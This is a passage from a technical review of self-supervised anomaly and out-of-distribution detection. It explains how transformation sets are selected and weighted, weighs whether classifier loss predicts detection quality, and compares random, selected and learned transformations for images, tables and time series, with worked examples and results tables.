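2. Train a network for 50 epochs with the main head and a head for each transformation in the set.
3. Measure the main head's loss on the validation images.

The transformation heads help to train the encoder, but their own losses don't count towards the result of the trial.

Trying all 128 sets would take 6,400 epochs, as many as eight of the 800-epoch runs used for the main results. That is a lot of training, but feasible. A pool of twenty transformations would have over a million sets, so larger pools need a search that skips unpromising sets.

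Mohseni and colleagues use Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each new trial in light of the earlier results. Their version is the *tree-structured Parzen estimator* (TPE), as implemented in the software package Optuna. Watanabe (2023), in *Tree-Structured Parzen Estimator*, explains how it works. The search starts with some random trials, ten by default in Optuna. It then sorts all trials so far by their loss and splits them into a small better group and a large worse group. For each possible set, it asks how typical the set is of the better group compared with the worse one:

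$$r(T) = \frac{p(T \mid \text{better group})}{p(T \mid \text{worse group})}$$

The search draws candidate sets that resemble the better group, trains a model using the set with the highest ratio, records the result and repeats.

Suppose there have been 40 trials and the better group holds the best four. These invented counts cover two of the seven transformations:

| | Rotation | Cutout |
|---|---|---|
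| Better trials that used it | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Worse trials that used it | 18 of 36 | 27 of 36 |
| Smoothed probability, better group | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| Smoothed probability, worse group | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Ratio if the set includes it | 1.60 | 0.54 |
| Ratio if the set leaves it out | 0.40 | 1.86 |

The smoothing moves each share towards one half, so that four lucky trials can't permanently rule out an option. In this example, each trial counts 80% for the option it used and 20% for the other. Counting only these two transformations, a set with rotation but without cutout gets a ratio of 1.60 × 1.86, or about 3.0, while a set with cutout but without rotation gets about 0.2. The search will therefore probably try more sets with rotation but without cutout.

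Multiplying the ratios treats each transformation separately, as the original TPE does. If blurring and sharpening helped only when used together, the separate counts could easily miss this. A later variant of TPE compares whole combinations and did better in most of Watanabe's tests. The search also tends to stay close to trials that went well, so it may never try a good set that looks nothing like the early successes.

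### Learning the weights from one training step

Once the set is fixed, one could in principle search for the weights in the same way, but they can take any value, and each trial requires training a network. Mohseni and colleagues instead treat the validation loss as a function of the weights $\lambda$ and minimise it by gradient descent.

Let $\theta$ be the network's parameters and $L_n$ the total of the losses that $\lambda_n$ multiplies. A step of plain gradient descent with learning rate $\alpha$ gives new parameters

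$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha \nabla\Big[\lambda_0 L_{\text{main}}(\theta) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \lambda_n L_n(\theta)\Big]$$

The weight $\lambda_n$ appears in only one term, so a small change in it moves the new parameters by

$$\frac{\partial \theta'}{\partial \lambda_n} = -\frac{\alpha}{N}\nabla L_n(\theta)$$

The validation loss depends on $\lambda_n$ only through $\theta'$. By the chain rule,

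$$\frac{d L_{\text{val}}(\theta')}{d\lambda_n} = -\frac{\alpha}{N}\, \nabla L_{\text{val}}(\theta') \cdot \nabla L_n(\theta)$$

The dot product is positive when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, so a step that reduces the transformation task's loss also reduces the validation loss. The derivative is then negative, and gradient descent raises the weight. If the gradients point in opposing directions, the weight falls.

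For example, suppose a network has two parameters and is trained on two transformation tasks with a learning rate of 0.1. The validation gradient after the step is (2, 1).

| | Gradient of the task | Dot product with (2, 1) | Derivative for the weight | Effect on the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Helpful task** | (1, 1) | 2 + 1 = 3 | −0.05 × 3 = −0.15 | Rises |
| **Harmful task** | (−1, 0.5) | −2 + 0.5 = −1.5 | −0.05 × −1.5 = +0.075 | Falls |

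Raising the helpful task's weight by 0.1 would have lowered the validation loss after this step by about 0.015. A task with gradient (1, −2) would have a dot product of zero, so its weight would not change.

Mohseni and colleagues look one step ahead, as in this derivation, and update the weights using Adam, a variant of gradient descent, with a learning rate of 0.01. Adam divides each update by the recent size of the gradient, so the sign and consistency of the derivative matter more than its size. If both weights in the example started at 1, the first update would change them to about 1.01 and 0.99, even though one derivative is twice as large as the other.

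Only the shared encoder's parameters affect the dot product. The validation loss doesn't depend on the parameters of a rotation head, and the rotation loss doesn't depend on those of the class head, so the parameters of both heads contribute zero. A task therefore gains weight when it changes the encoder in a way that helps classification. The weight doesn't depend on how well the task's own head detects outliers, although it later determines how much that head counts in the detection score.

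### What selection and weighting added

Mohseni and colleagues tested the two steps separately with CIFAR-10 as the training data and CIFAR-100 as the outliers, training each network for 200 epochs:

| Transformations and weights | AUROC (%) | Gain over the first row |
|---|---|---|
| All seven, equal weights | 90.36 | – |
| All seven, learned weights | 91.72 | +1.36 |
| Selected set | 92.90 | +2.54 |
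| Selected set, learned weights | 93.12 | +2.76 |
| Search guided by real outliers | 93.24 | +2.88 |

Selecting the set of transformations accounts for most of the gain. Learning the weights helps when all seven are used, but adds only 0.22 points once the search has removed the unhelpful ones.

That last difference could be noise. On CIFAR-10, the method's average over six OOD sets varies by 0.13 points from run to run, and a result on a single OOD set probably varies more. If 0.13 is a standard deviation, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 0.18. So the evidence that weights improve a well-chosen set of transformations is weak, but the 2.54-point gain from selection is far too large to dismiss as noise.

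Using every transformation is a poor default. In the main comparison by Mohseni and colleagues, the rotation-based detector scored 91.91% on the same pair of image sets, compared with 90.36% for all seven transformations weighted equally. The two experiments used different training lengths and detection scores, so the 1.5-point gap is only a rough guide. But rotation was the best single choice on CIFAR-10, and the weaker tasks plausibly took up some of the encoder's capacity.

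The bottom row has the most encouraging result for the criterion. Guiding the search with real outliers improved the result by only 0.12 points, so on this pair the validation loss was almost as good a guide as the outliers themselves. The outlier-guided search may also have missed the best set, in which case in-domain selection leaves more than 0.12 points of room for improvement.

#### Why gradients alone fall short

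Learning the weights for all seven transformations achieved about half the gain of the search, although in principle it could also select transformations, since a weight of zero removes a task from the loss. Mohseni and colleagues explain that gradient-based optimisation didn't capture how the transformation itself affected training.

They are rather vague about this, but a one-step gradient measures only whether a task helps classification on the next step. A rotation task might do little for the classification head at first and still help the encoder represent shape better after thirty epochs. Each trial in the search runs for 50 epochs, so it can capture at least some of these slower effects.

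Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, studied this kind of failure for learning rates. They tuned the learning rate to give the lowest loss a short way ahead, and even with a horizon of 100 steps the values they got were too small by several orders of magnitude. Training on small batches makes the parameters jitter, and a smaller learning rate lowers the loss at once by reducing the jitter. Later in training, the loss is higher than it would have been with a larger learning rate, because the network makes hardly any progress in directions where the loss falls gently.

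That study didn't cover task weights, but $\lambda_n$ multiplies a task's gradient, so it acts much like a learning rate for that task, and the bias may well carry over. If so, a one-step rule would tend to undervalue tasks whose gradients are noisy and whose benefits appear slowly.

The factor $1/N$ may also contribute. With seven transformations, each task's loss is initially multiplied by 1/7. If five weights fall to zero, the remaining two tasks still have a multiplier of 1/7 each, whereas they would have 1/2 each in a set of only two. Their weights would have to rise from 1 to 3.5 to match that.

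### Does better classification mean better detection?

The ablation is a direct test of the criterion, but it covers a single pair of image sets. Trusting the criterion elsewhere requires an argument, which rests on three assumptions:

- A set of transformations that looks good after 50 epochs is still good after full training.
- A network with a lower validation loss on familiar images is better at detecting unfamiliar ones.
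- This holds for a detector that uses the transformation heads as well as the class head.

#### From 50 epochs to a full run

The ablation gives some support for this assumption, since sets chosen after 50 epochs still helped at 200. But the main results come from 800 epochs, and extra tasks may slow learning early on and help only later. Choosing after 50 epochs would exclude such tasks. Wu and colleagues found that the loss after a short run at a fixed learning rate had little relation to the final loss under a schedule that later lowered the rate. This finding, too, concerns learning rates, and 50 epochs is much longer than the horizons they studied, so it is a reason to check the assumption rather than reject it.

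#### The argument from calibration

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, give a theoretical reason to expect good classifiers to be good detectors. Open-set recognition is the task of noticing that an image belongs to none of the training classes, which is close to OOD detection with new classes as the outliers. Their argument uses *calibration*. A classifier is perfectly calibrated if it correctly classifies 70% of the images to which it gives a top probability of 70%, and likewise for every other probability.

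With unlimited training data, a classifier that reaches the lowest possible cross-entropy is perfectly calibrated. So a classifier with a lower loss on new images is probably closer to calibrated, and its low probabilities are a more reliable sign that something is wrong. If low probability also indicates an unfamiliar class, better classifiers should be better detectors.

This argument suits the criterion of Mohseni and colleagues because it concerns the loss itself rather than accuracy. Its last step is weak, because calibration is a property of the classifier's predictions on familiar images. Two classifiers could give identical predictions on every CIFAR-10 image, and so be equally well calibrated, while one gives low-confidence predictions for house numbers and the other classifies them all as trucks with 99% confidence. The theory doesn't rule out the second classifier. Vaze and colleagues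 themselves present the theory as a reason to expect a link, which they then measure.

#### Evidence for the link

Across six small benchmarks and three training methods, Vaze and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between accuracy on the known classes and AUROC for detecting unknown ones. But the data points come from different image sets, and handwritten digits are easier than photographs both to classify and to tell from unseen classes. A strong correlation would therefore appear even if improving a classifier on any one image set did not improve detection.

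Their ImageNet results avoid this problem, because all the models have the same known and unknown classes. Across several kinds of architecture, the correlation was 0.88 for unknown classes similar to the training classes and 0.63 for dissimilar ones. Within the ResNet family it was 0.99 and 1.00. But those ResNets differ in architecture, and larger networks may have better features for both purposes, whereas choosing transformations changes only the training.

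In the most relevant experiment, Vaze and colleagues improved the training of a small network on a subset of ImageNet without changing its architecture. Longer training, stronger augmentation and other refinements raised accuracy, and detection of unknown classes rose with it. With these changes and a score based on the largest logit, an ordinary classifier beat the best published methods on four of six benchmarks. Stronger augmentation is close to what Algorithm 1 selects, so the experiment is fairly good evidence that training changes that help classification can also help detection.

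#### Evidence against it

A later paper involving two of the same researchers, *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024), reports that better accuracy went with better detection on small image sets but with worse detection on large ones.

*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) is the most controlled study of the question. It compares 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet but with different methods: augmentations, contrastive learning, modern training recipes, and adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network. Each network was tested with 21 detection scores on eight OOD sets.

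Detection improved with accuracy up to the level of the standard ResNet-50, which classifies 76.19% of images correctly. The rank correlation between accuracy and detection was 0.38 up to that level, −0.082 above it, and 0.04 over all networks. Accuracy is therefore uninformative about detection above the ResNet-50's level, where the negative correlation is too small to suggest that accurate networks are bad detectors.

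The positive part of the trend also needs careful interpretation, because most of the networks below the standard accuracy had gone through adversarial training, which lowers accuracy. Their results show that damaging a classifier tends to damage detection, but they are of little help in choosing between several good classifiers.

Some techniques that raise accuracy may directly hurt detection. Krumpl and colleagues point to MixUp, which blends two training images and their labels, and CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another. Networks trained this way had more compressed features and a narrower range of top logits, so the scores of familiar and unfamiliar images overlapped more. None of the seven transformations in the pool blends images, but the supervised loss also trains the class-predicting heads on altered images. The criterion would favour any such training that lowers the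 validation loss, regardless of its effect on the scores of outliers.

The conflicting results can be reconciled if the link is strong for weak classifiers and fades as classifiers get stronger, as Krumpl and colleagues suggest. It is unclear where the CIFAR-10 networks fall in that range. The small-scale results of Wang and colleagues favour the criterion on CIFAR, but ImageNet-30 lies between the small and large datasets in these studies.

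#### How much of the link is arithmetic

Part of the link between accuracy and detection follows from how AUROC works. Misclassified images tend to get low top probabilities, so a detector easily mistakes them for outliers. AUROC averages over all pairs of a familiar and an unfamiliar image, so it splits into two parts:

$$\text{AUROC} = a \cdot \text{AUROC}_{\text{correct}} + (1 - a)\cdot \text{AUROC}_{\text{incorrect}}$$

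where $a$ is the classifier's accuracy, and the two AUROCs compare outliers with the correctly and the incorrectly classified images. For the maximum softmax probability, Krumpl and colleagues measured averages of 90.72% and 67.70%. At an accuracy of 76%, the formula gives an overall AUROC of 85.2%. At 80% it gives 86.1%. The detector seems to have improved by almost a point, though it separates each group of images from the outliers exactly as well as before.

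This can't explain the whole link, because detection on correctly classified images alone followed the same rise and fall. It probably doesn't explain the ablation either. An ordinary ResNet-18 that Wang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 was 95.45% accurate, so it misclassified fewer than 5% of images. If the AUROC is about 23 points lower on misclassified images there too, removing every error would raise the overall AUROC by about one point. Selection and weighting raised it by 2.76 points. The chosen transformations must therefore have also helped in some other way, such as by making the class probabilities for outliers less extreme or the transformation heads more useful.

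#### From the class head to all the heads

Whether accuracy predicts detection depends on the score. In the experiments of Krumpl and colleagues, when accuracy was low, detection improved steeply with accuracy for scores based on class probabilities and more gradually for scores based on distances between features. At high accuracy, some scores got clearly worse and others hardly changed. The match between training method and score accounted for 21% of the variation in AUROC, more than either did on its own. *TS-OOD* (2025), which tested detectors on time series such as sensor readings, found nearly the reverse pattern, with accuracy predicting detection strongly for distance-based scores and less strongly for classification-based ones.

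None of these studies tested a score that combines a class head with transformation heads. The validation loss ignores the transformation heads, although on CIFAR-100 the ensemble of all heads scored five AUROC points higher than the main head alone. The search therefore does not favour a set of transformations whose heads detect outliers very well unless the set also helps the main head to classify.

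CSI's results on CIFAR-10 suggest that this can matter. Its features were slightly worse than SimCLR's for classification but much better for detecting outliers, so someone choosing between them by classification would have picked SimCLR. The comparison isn't exact, since it involves contrastive training and a classifier added afterwards.

### One pair, no labels and a short list

The ablation used the pair for which selection was least likely to fail. On CIFAR-10, rotation is a strong choice that many researchers would have made without the criterion. CIFAR-100 would be a harder test, because rotation made detection worse on most OOD sets there. The method beats the rotation-based detector on CIFAR-100, but we can't tell how much of that lead comes from the selection criterion, because the two methods also differ in other ways.

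A more thorough check would be to train all 128 transformation sets for 50 epochs and compare their ranking by validation loss with their ranking by AUROC on several OOD datasets. The outliers would be used only to evaluate the criterion. This would also show whether the chosen set does reasonably well on most outliers or just happens to suit CIFAR-100.

A more basic difficulty is that the criterion is a classification loss, which can't be computed without class labels. Mohseni and colleagues also report results without labels, dropping the main loss from training, but they don't say what guides the search in that case.

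They may have reused the sets and weights found with labels. The detector would then depend on class labels, even though its final training ignores them, and someone with only unlabelled images couldn't repeat the procedure. Or they may have used the validation loss of the transformation tasks. This would be a poor criterion because it favours easy tasks, such as recognising the black patches that left Yoo and colleagues' detector performing at chance level. Learning the weights by minimising a weighted sum of these losses would be worse, since setting every weight to zero makes the sum zero.

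The same problem is more extreme in the one-class setting. If every image has the same label, a class head has only one possible output, so its loss is always zero. All 128 sets then have the same loss, and the gradient for every weight is zero.

Finally, the search can only choose from the transformations in its pool. There are seven, each with a few fixed levels, and Yoo and colleagues found that the strength of an alteration can decide whether it helps or harms. Earlier work had already shown that two of the seven, rotation and translation, detect outliers well on these same benchmarks, so knowledge of past test results had shaped the pool. Mohseni and colleagues rate their own method as having no dependency on hyperparameters tied to the outliers, and the rotation-based detector and CSI as having a low dependency. That rating is fair for the choice within the pool, but the pool was chosen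 by hand, much as the designers of the other two detectors chose their transformations.

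## Other ways to choose transformations without OOD examples

The validation-loss criterion needs class labels and a predefined pool of transformations. Much of the data people want to check for outliers has neither. For example, rotation is meaningless for a table of blood tests, and sensor recordings often have no class labels.

Most methods for such data use only the training data, and either draw the transformations at random or learn them together with the detector. A few also use unlabelled data from the setting where the detector will run. Those data may contain outliers, so this is a weaker condition than using in-domain data alone. Most of this work calls outliers "anomalies".

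### Drawing the transformations at random

Bergman and Hoshen (2020), in *Classification-Based Anomaly Detection for General Data*, extended Golan and El-Yaniv's method to data other than images. Their detector, GOAD, treats each input $x$ as a list of numbers, such as one row of a table. Transformation $m$ multiplies the list by a matrix and adds a constant vector:

$$T_m(x) = W_m x + b_m$$

For tables, GOAD draws every entry of $W_m$ from a normal distribution and sets $b_m$ to zero, so each transformed value is a random weighted sum of the columns. Rotating, mirroring and shifting an image are special cases of multiplying by a matrix, because each only moves pixel values to new positions. Drawing a random matrix requires no knowledge of the data, and any number of matrices can be drawn.

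GOAD also changes how the network names the transformation. The network $f$ turns each transformed input into features, and the centre $c_m$ is the average of these features over the training data after transformation $m$. Training moves each input towards the centre of its own transformation and away from the nearest other centre. If $d_j$ is the squared distance from $f(T_m(x))$ to centre $c_j$, and there are $M$ transformations, the probability of transformation $j$ is

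$$P(j \mid T_m(x)) = \frac{e^{-d_j} + \varepsilon}{\sum_{i} e^{-d_i} + M\varepsilon}$$

The detection score adds up the negative log-probabilities of the right answers, as in earlier detectors.

The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents confident answers far from the training data. Suppose there are two transformations. A familiar input with squared distances of 0.5 and 4 to their centres gets a probability of 97% for the nearer one. Without $\varepsilon$, an outlier far from both centres, with squared distances of 100 and 103, would get 95%. If $\varepsilon$ is one millionth, the familiar input still gets 97%, but the outlier gets 50%.

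Apart from $\varepsilon$, using distances changes less than it seems to. The negative squared distance can be written as

$$-\lVert f - c_j \rVert^2 = -\lVert f \rVert^2 + 2\,c_j \cdot f - \lVert c_j \rVert^2$$

The first term is the same for every transformation, so it cancels in the softmax. The remaining terms are a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, which is what an ordinary softmax head computes. So it is not very surprising that *Self-supervise, Refine, Repeat* (2021) calls the distance-based formulation unnecessary, after an ordinary classifier gave similar or slightly worse results on the same tables. Bergman and Hoshen also got a better result with ordinary softmax on one of their four tables.

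#### Images and tables

On one-class CIFAR-10, GOAD averaged an AUROC of 88.2%, compared with 86.0% for Golan and El-Yaniv's detector, using the same 72 hand-picked transformations. Random transformations don't solve the problem of choosing transformations for photographs. Bergman and Hoshen report that random matrices were not competitive on images, because they scramble the pixels and a convolutional network relies on which pixels are neighbours.

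In the same experiments, Bergman and Hoshen found that Golan and El-Yaniv's detector dropped from 86.0% to 81.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 93.5% to 79.8% on Fashion-MNIST without the Dirichlet fit. These results cast doubt on Golan and El-Yaniv's remark that the detector did only slightly worse without it.

On tabular data, random matrices worked well when there was plenty of data. The threshold in these tests flags exactly as many rows as there are anomalies, so the F1 score equals the share of anomalies caught. On a set of network connections where the anomalies were attacks, GOAD caught 98.9%, compared with 95.9% for an ensemble of autoencoders. On a small set of heart-rhythm records, GOAD and the ensemble were nearly equal, at 52.0% and 51.5%.

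Detection on the network data was poor with fewer than 16 random matrices. With 16 or more, accuracy stayed about the same, and on the small medical sets extra matrices mainly made results vary less between runs. GOAD used 256 matrices on most tables, so scoring one row takes 256 passes through a small neural network.

Random matrices remove the need to choose transformations, but the model and the number of training epochs still have to be chosen. Bergman and Hoshen got their best results on the two medical tabular datasets by training a linear model for one epoch, while the largest tabular dataset needed a deep network and 25 epochs. Finding these settings by comparing detection results would require examples of anomalies.

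### Keeping the best random draws

Some random transformations are bound to be nearly useless, for instance because they resemble one that is already in the set. Hay and Liberman (2023), in *SORTAD*, generate many candidates for tabular data and keep the best. Each candidate splits the columns into two groups, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and uses random polynomials $F$ and $G$ to mix them:

$$y_2 = x_2 + F(x_1), \qquad y_1 = x_1 + G(y_2)$$

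The transformation loses no information, since subtracting the polynomials in reverse order recovers the original row.

SORTAD generates 20 candidates at a time, keeps the one with the best score and repeats this until it has between 5 and 22 transformations. Let $x_i^{(m)}$ be training row $i$ after candidate $m$, $c_m$ the centre of all the rows after that candidate, and $c_{m'}$ the centres for the transformations already chosen. With the sign set so that higher is better, the score is

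$$q_m = (1-\beta)\sum_i \min_{m'} \big|x_i^{(m)} - c_{m'}\big| \;-\; \beta \sum_i \big|x_i^{(m)} - c_m\big|$$

The left-hand sum is large when the transformed rows lie far from those of earlier transformations. The right-hand sum penalises rows that are spread out. (Hay and Liberman print the opposite sign, but their own illustration gives the better transformation the higher score.)

For example, suppose the rows have one column, the only earlier centre is at 0, and $\beta$ is one half. A candidate that turns three rows into 9, 10 and 11 has a total distance of 30 from the earlier centre and a total spread of 2, so it scores 14. A candidate that turns them into −1, 1 and 3 has a total distance of 5 and a total spread of 4, so it scores 0.5.

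#### Anomalies that are too easy to recognise

The selection score is higher for transformations that are easy to tell apart on training data, but it doesn't measure whether they are also easy to tell apart on anomalies. A transformation that added 1,000 to every column would score extremely well, and a network could recognise it on any row, anomalous or not. The black patches in Yoo and colleagues' experiments failed for the same reason.

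Hay and Liberman found an even worse case in a data set of hazardous emails. There were five transformations, so a uniform guess would give each a probability of 20%. The network gave the right transformation a probability of about 25% for two normal rows and more than 99% for two anomalies. It had probably learned that extreme values are typical of one transformation, and the anomalies had more extreme values than any normal row. The average-probability score would rank these anomalies as the most familiar rows in the sample.

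SORTAD deals with this by changing the detection score. It calculates the Dirichlet score and, in the problematic cases, measures how far that score is from its average on the training data. A row can then look suspicious because the network recognises its transformation too confidently. This is a sensible repair, but it is needed because the selection rule doesn't prevent the problem.

The comparison covers ten tabular datasets. The "gain over chance" below is the share of anomalies that a method caught, divided by the share that flagging the same number of rows at random would catch. Each threshold was set to flag 3% of the training data. RecTrans is an earlier detector that uses random polynomials without selecting among them.

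| Method | Gain over chance | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SORTAD | 17.74 | 90.7 |
| RecTrans | 14.43 | 86.0 |
| One-class support vector machine | 13.85 | 91.8 |
| GOAD | 12.90 | 80.6 |

SORTAD had the best gain over chance, but the support vector machine, a much older method, had a slightly higher AUROC. Hay and Liberman give more weight to the low threshold, which is reasonable because a fraud department can investigate only a few transactions.

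The comparison gives SORTAD an advantage, however, because Hay and Liberman tuned its number of transformations and epochs on data that contained anomalies but left the support vector machine at its default settings. The selection rule uses no anomaly labels, and the best evidence for it comes from a separate test on two of the tables, where detection improved as SORTAD chose from more candidates.

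### Learning the transformations

A detector can also learn its transformations instead of choosing among random ones. *Neural Transformation Learning for Deep Anomaly Detection Beyond Images* (Qiu, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2021) introduced NeuTraL AD, in which each transformation is a small network that trains together with the encoder. One version of this network outputs a mask of numbers between 0 and 1 and multiplies the input by it. On spoken digits, represented by the strength of each frequency over time, some learned masks blacked out entire frequency bands.

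The usual losses don't work here, because the transformations can adapt to make the task trivial. With the naming loss, each transformation could replace its input with a fixed signal unique to that transformation. The network would then name every transformation perfectly, even on anomalies. With the SimCLR loss, which rewards similarity between two versions of an input, the transformations could leave the input unchanged. Qiu and colleagues prove that each of these useless solutions minimises the corresponding loss.

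Their own loss asks each transformed version, or view, to be more similar to the original than to the other views. Let $u_k = e^{\mathrm{sim}/\tau}$ for view $k$ and the original, and let $v_{kj}$ be the same quantity for views $k$ and $j$, with cosine similarity and temperature as in CSI's contrastive loss. For an input with $K$ views, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{k} \log \frac{u_k}{u_k + \sum_{j \neq k} v_{kj}}$$

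The same formula is also the detection score. It uses only one input and its views, so the score doesn't depend on the other inputs in the batch.

#### A small example

With two views and a temperature of 1, the loss takes these values:

| The two views | Similarity to the original | Similarity to each other | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical to each other, unrelated to the original | 0 | 1 | 2.63 |
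| Both identical to the original | 1 | 1 | 1.39 |
| Both slightly different from the original | 0.9 | 0.62 | 1.13 |
| Unrelated to the original, opposite to each other | 0 | −1 | 0.63 |
| Best possible arrangement | 0.25 | −0.875 | 0.56 |

In the best arrangement, $u$ is 1.28 for each view and $v$ is 0.42 for the pair. The fraction is 1.28/(1.28 + 0.42), or 0.755, so each view contributes 0.28 to the loss.

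Copying the original is a poor solution because it makes the views identical to each other. Moving them apart lowers the loss, but moving them too far from the original raises it again. With only two views, this rise is small. Views entirely unrelated to the original have a loss just 0.07 higher than the best arrangement.

The pull grows with the number of views, because many vectors cannot all point away from each other. With enough features, minimising the loss for $K$ views gives a similarity to the original of $(K-1)/2K$, which is 0.25 for two views and 0.46 for twelve.

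A network could still minimise the loss and detect nothing. If it gave every input the same ideal arrangement of vectors, anomalies would get the same score as familiar inputs. Qiu and colleagues prove only that two particular useless solutions don't minimise the loss, namely copying the input and giving each view its own fixed vector at right angles to the others. Their networks have no bias terms, which probably makes constant outputs harder to learn. The detection results show that training did find a useful solution on most of their data.

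#### Learned, hand-made and random transformations

Qiu and colleagues tested three self-supervised detectors on time series, each with twelve transformations. The hand-made ones reverse the series in time, reverse the order of its channels or shift it by a quarter of its length. The local outlier factor is an older method that flags inputs in sparser regions than their neighbours. The figures are one-class AUROCs in percent:

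| Data | Local outlier factor | Random (GOAD) | Hand-made | Learned (NeuTraL AD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken Arabic digits | 98.3 | 94.7 | 96.7 | 98.9 |
| Naval hand signals | 89.2 | 87.1 | 78.4 | 94.5 |
| Handwritten characters | 97.8 | 97.7 | 97.9 | 99.3 |
| Walking, running, sawing, mimicked seizures | 56.1 | 76.7 | 80.4 | 92.6 |
| Badminton and squash strokes | 57.4 | 79.9 | 87.7 | 86.5 |

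Learned transformations did best on four of the five datasets. On the naval signals, hand-made transformations did worse than random ones, so intuitions about images don't reliably apply to movement data.

The table doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from learning the transformations, because the hand-made transformations were used with the naming loss and the learned ones with the contrastive loss. CSI had already shown on images that contrastive learning can improve detection even when the transformation stays the same. Training hand-made transformations with Qiu and colleagues' loss would separate the effect of the transformations from that of the loss.

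NeuTraL AD also did best on the four tabular datasets used to test GOAD. It detected 60.3% of the abnormal heart rhythms, compared with 52.0% for GOAD, and 76.8% of the thyroid anomalies, compared with 74.5%. Both methods detected more than 98% of the anomalies in the two large network datasets. NeuTraL AD used eleven transformations, while GOAD used 64 or 256.

The advantage is less clear when the normal data are varied. When all classes but one were treated as normal, the local outlier factor beat NeuTraL AD on spoken digits (93.1% to 85.1%) and on handwritten characters (90.3% to 87.4%).

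For the time series, Qiu and colleagues used 10% of the test set to choose whether the learned networks should multiply the input by a mask, add something to it or replace it. Test sets contain anomalies, so this step used more than in-domain data. It probably had little effect, because the choice hardly mattered with about ten or more transformations on the two data sets where they compared the options. They don't expect learned transformations to help on images, where good hand-made ones already exist.

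### Which part of a time-series detector does the work

*NeuCoReClass AD* (Sánchez-Ferrera, Mori and colleagues, 2025) trains learned transformations on several tasks at once. One of its twelve transformations leaves the time series unchanged. A contrastive loss groups the views by transformation, a naming head identifies the transformation, and a decoder tries to reconstruct the original series from each view. The decoder is meant to stop the transformations from replacing every series with the same fixed signal, since the original could not be recovered from such a signal.

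The detector learns the weights of the three tasks from the training data. A task with loss $\ell$ contributes

$$\frac{\ell}{2\sigma^2} + \ln(1+\sigma)$$

to the total, where $\sigma$ is a number that the network learns, so the task's weight is $1/2\sigma^2$. Raising $\sigma$ lowers the weight, but the logarithm penalises this, so the network can't simply switch every task off. For a fixed loss, the best $\sigma$ satisfies $\ell = \sigma^3/(1+\sigma)$. Tasks with losses of 0.083, 0.5 and 2.67 would then get weights of 2, 0.5 and 0.125.

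The rule therefore favours easy tasks. This helps the detection score, which uses the same weights, because failure at a task is a poor sign of an anomaly if the network also fails at it on familiar inputs. But the rule also gives a large weight to a naming task that the network can solve on any input. Mohseni and colleagues' weights depend on whether a task helps classification, which is a more demanding test but requires class labels.

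Sánchez-Ferrera and colleagues tested their detector on 144 problems from 20 data sets. In half of the problems, one class was normal. In the other half, all classes but one were normal. These are average AUROCs in percent:

| Method | One normal class | All but one class normal |
|---|---|---|
| Local outlier factor | 70.2 | 62.6 |
| Deep SVDD | 73.6 | 60.4 |
| Plain autoencoder | 71.3 | 59.9 |
| Hand-made transformations | 66.6 | 63.3 |
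| NeuTraL AD | 70.2 | 61.1 |
| NeuCoReClass AD | 73.2 | 66.6 |

NeuCoReClass AD did well with varied normal data, but statistical tests found no significant differences among the leading methods. NeuTraL AD was no better than the local outlier factor, and it did worse than hand-made transformations when most classes were normal. It had done much better in its original tests. One reason may be that Qiu and colleagues selected data sets on which ordinary classifiers do well, whereas the later study used the first data sets in the archive that met basic conditions on size and format.

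The ablation is more informative about the transformations:

| Tasks used | One normal class | All but one class normal |
|---|---|---|
| Naming | 61.2 | 54.7 |
| Contrastive | 67.7 | 56.7 |
| Reconstruction | 72.8 | 66.8 |
| All three | 73.2 | 66.6 |

Reconstruction alone scored within half a point of the full detector. Naming alone scored close to chance when most classes were normal. This would be expected if learning favours transformations that are easy to name, a problem Qiu and colleagues warned of in their proof. The ablation doesn't test that explanation, though, and hand-made transformations scored higher than learned ones when naming was the only task.

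The learned transformations may still have helped with reconstruction. The version that used only reconstruction beat the plain autoencoder by 1.5 points with one normal class and by 6.9 points with most classes normal. Recovering a series from altered views may force the network to learn more about normal data. Alternatively, the gain may come from averaging over twelve views or from the many extra parameters.

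Sánchez-Ferrera and colleagues keep the contrastive task because it helped separate different kinds of anomaly on one data set, though their results give little reason to include it for detection.

#### Scoring only the unaltered series

The follow-up, *ProtoX-AD* (Sánchez-Ferrera, Wetzer and colleagues, 2026), is a detector that explains why it flags a time series. It accepts hand-made or learned transformations. For each one, it learns several *prototypes*, which are typical examples in the encoder's feature space. It identifies which transformation produced a view by comparing the view with all the prototypes. A decoder can turn a prototype back into a time series for a person to inspect.

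ProtoX-AD doesn't alter a new series before scoring it. The network receives the series as it is, and the score is the negative log-probability of the answer "unaltered":

$$s(x) = -\log p(\text{unaltered} \mid x)$$

An engineer searching for water leaks could use enlarged copies of normal consumption in training, because a leak increases the flow. If the network then takes a series for an enlarged normal one, the closest prototype shows the operator what such a series looks like. The score rises from 0.11 at a probability of 90% to 3.00 at a probability of 5%.

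ProtoX-AD's score needs only one pass through the network, but it lacks a safeguard of the earlier detectors. Those detectors apply every transformation in turn, so a network that always predicts the same one is usually wrong. In ProtoX-AD, a network that classified every anomaly as "unaltered" would give anomalies the lowest possible score. The detector therefore depends on anomalies looking like altered normal data, a property Yoo and colleagues call alignment.

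In reported tests on three time-series problems, ProtoX-AD detected anomalies about as well as a comparable network without prototypes. It helps users choose transformations mainly by showing them which transformation an anomaly resembles. This requires examples of anomalies, so it helps after deployment rather than before.

### Looking at unlabelled data as well

A method that needs no labelled outliers may still use unlabelled ones to choose its transformations. For example, if a factory photographs its first thousand parts without inspecting them and 5% are defective, the collection contains fifty unlabelled outliers. These can reveal which transformation would produce similar images. A method using only in-domain data lacks this information, so researchers comparing the two should state the difference.

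*Self-Tuning Self-Supervised Image Anomaly Detection* (ST-SSAD) adjusts an alteration so that the altered training images align with unlabelled test data. It can't align them with defects that are missing from the test data, so a defect that first appears later may call for another alteration.

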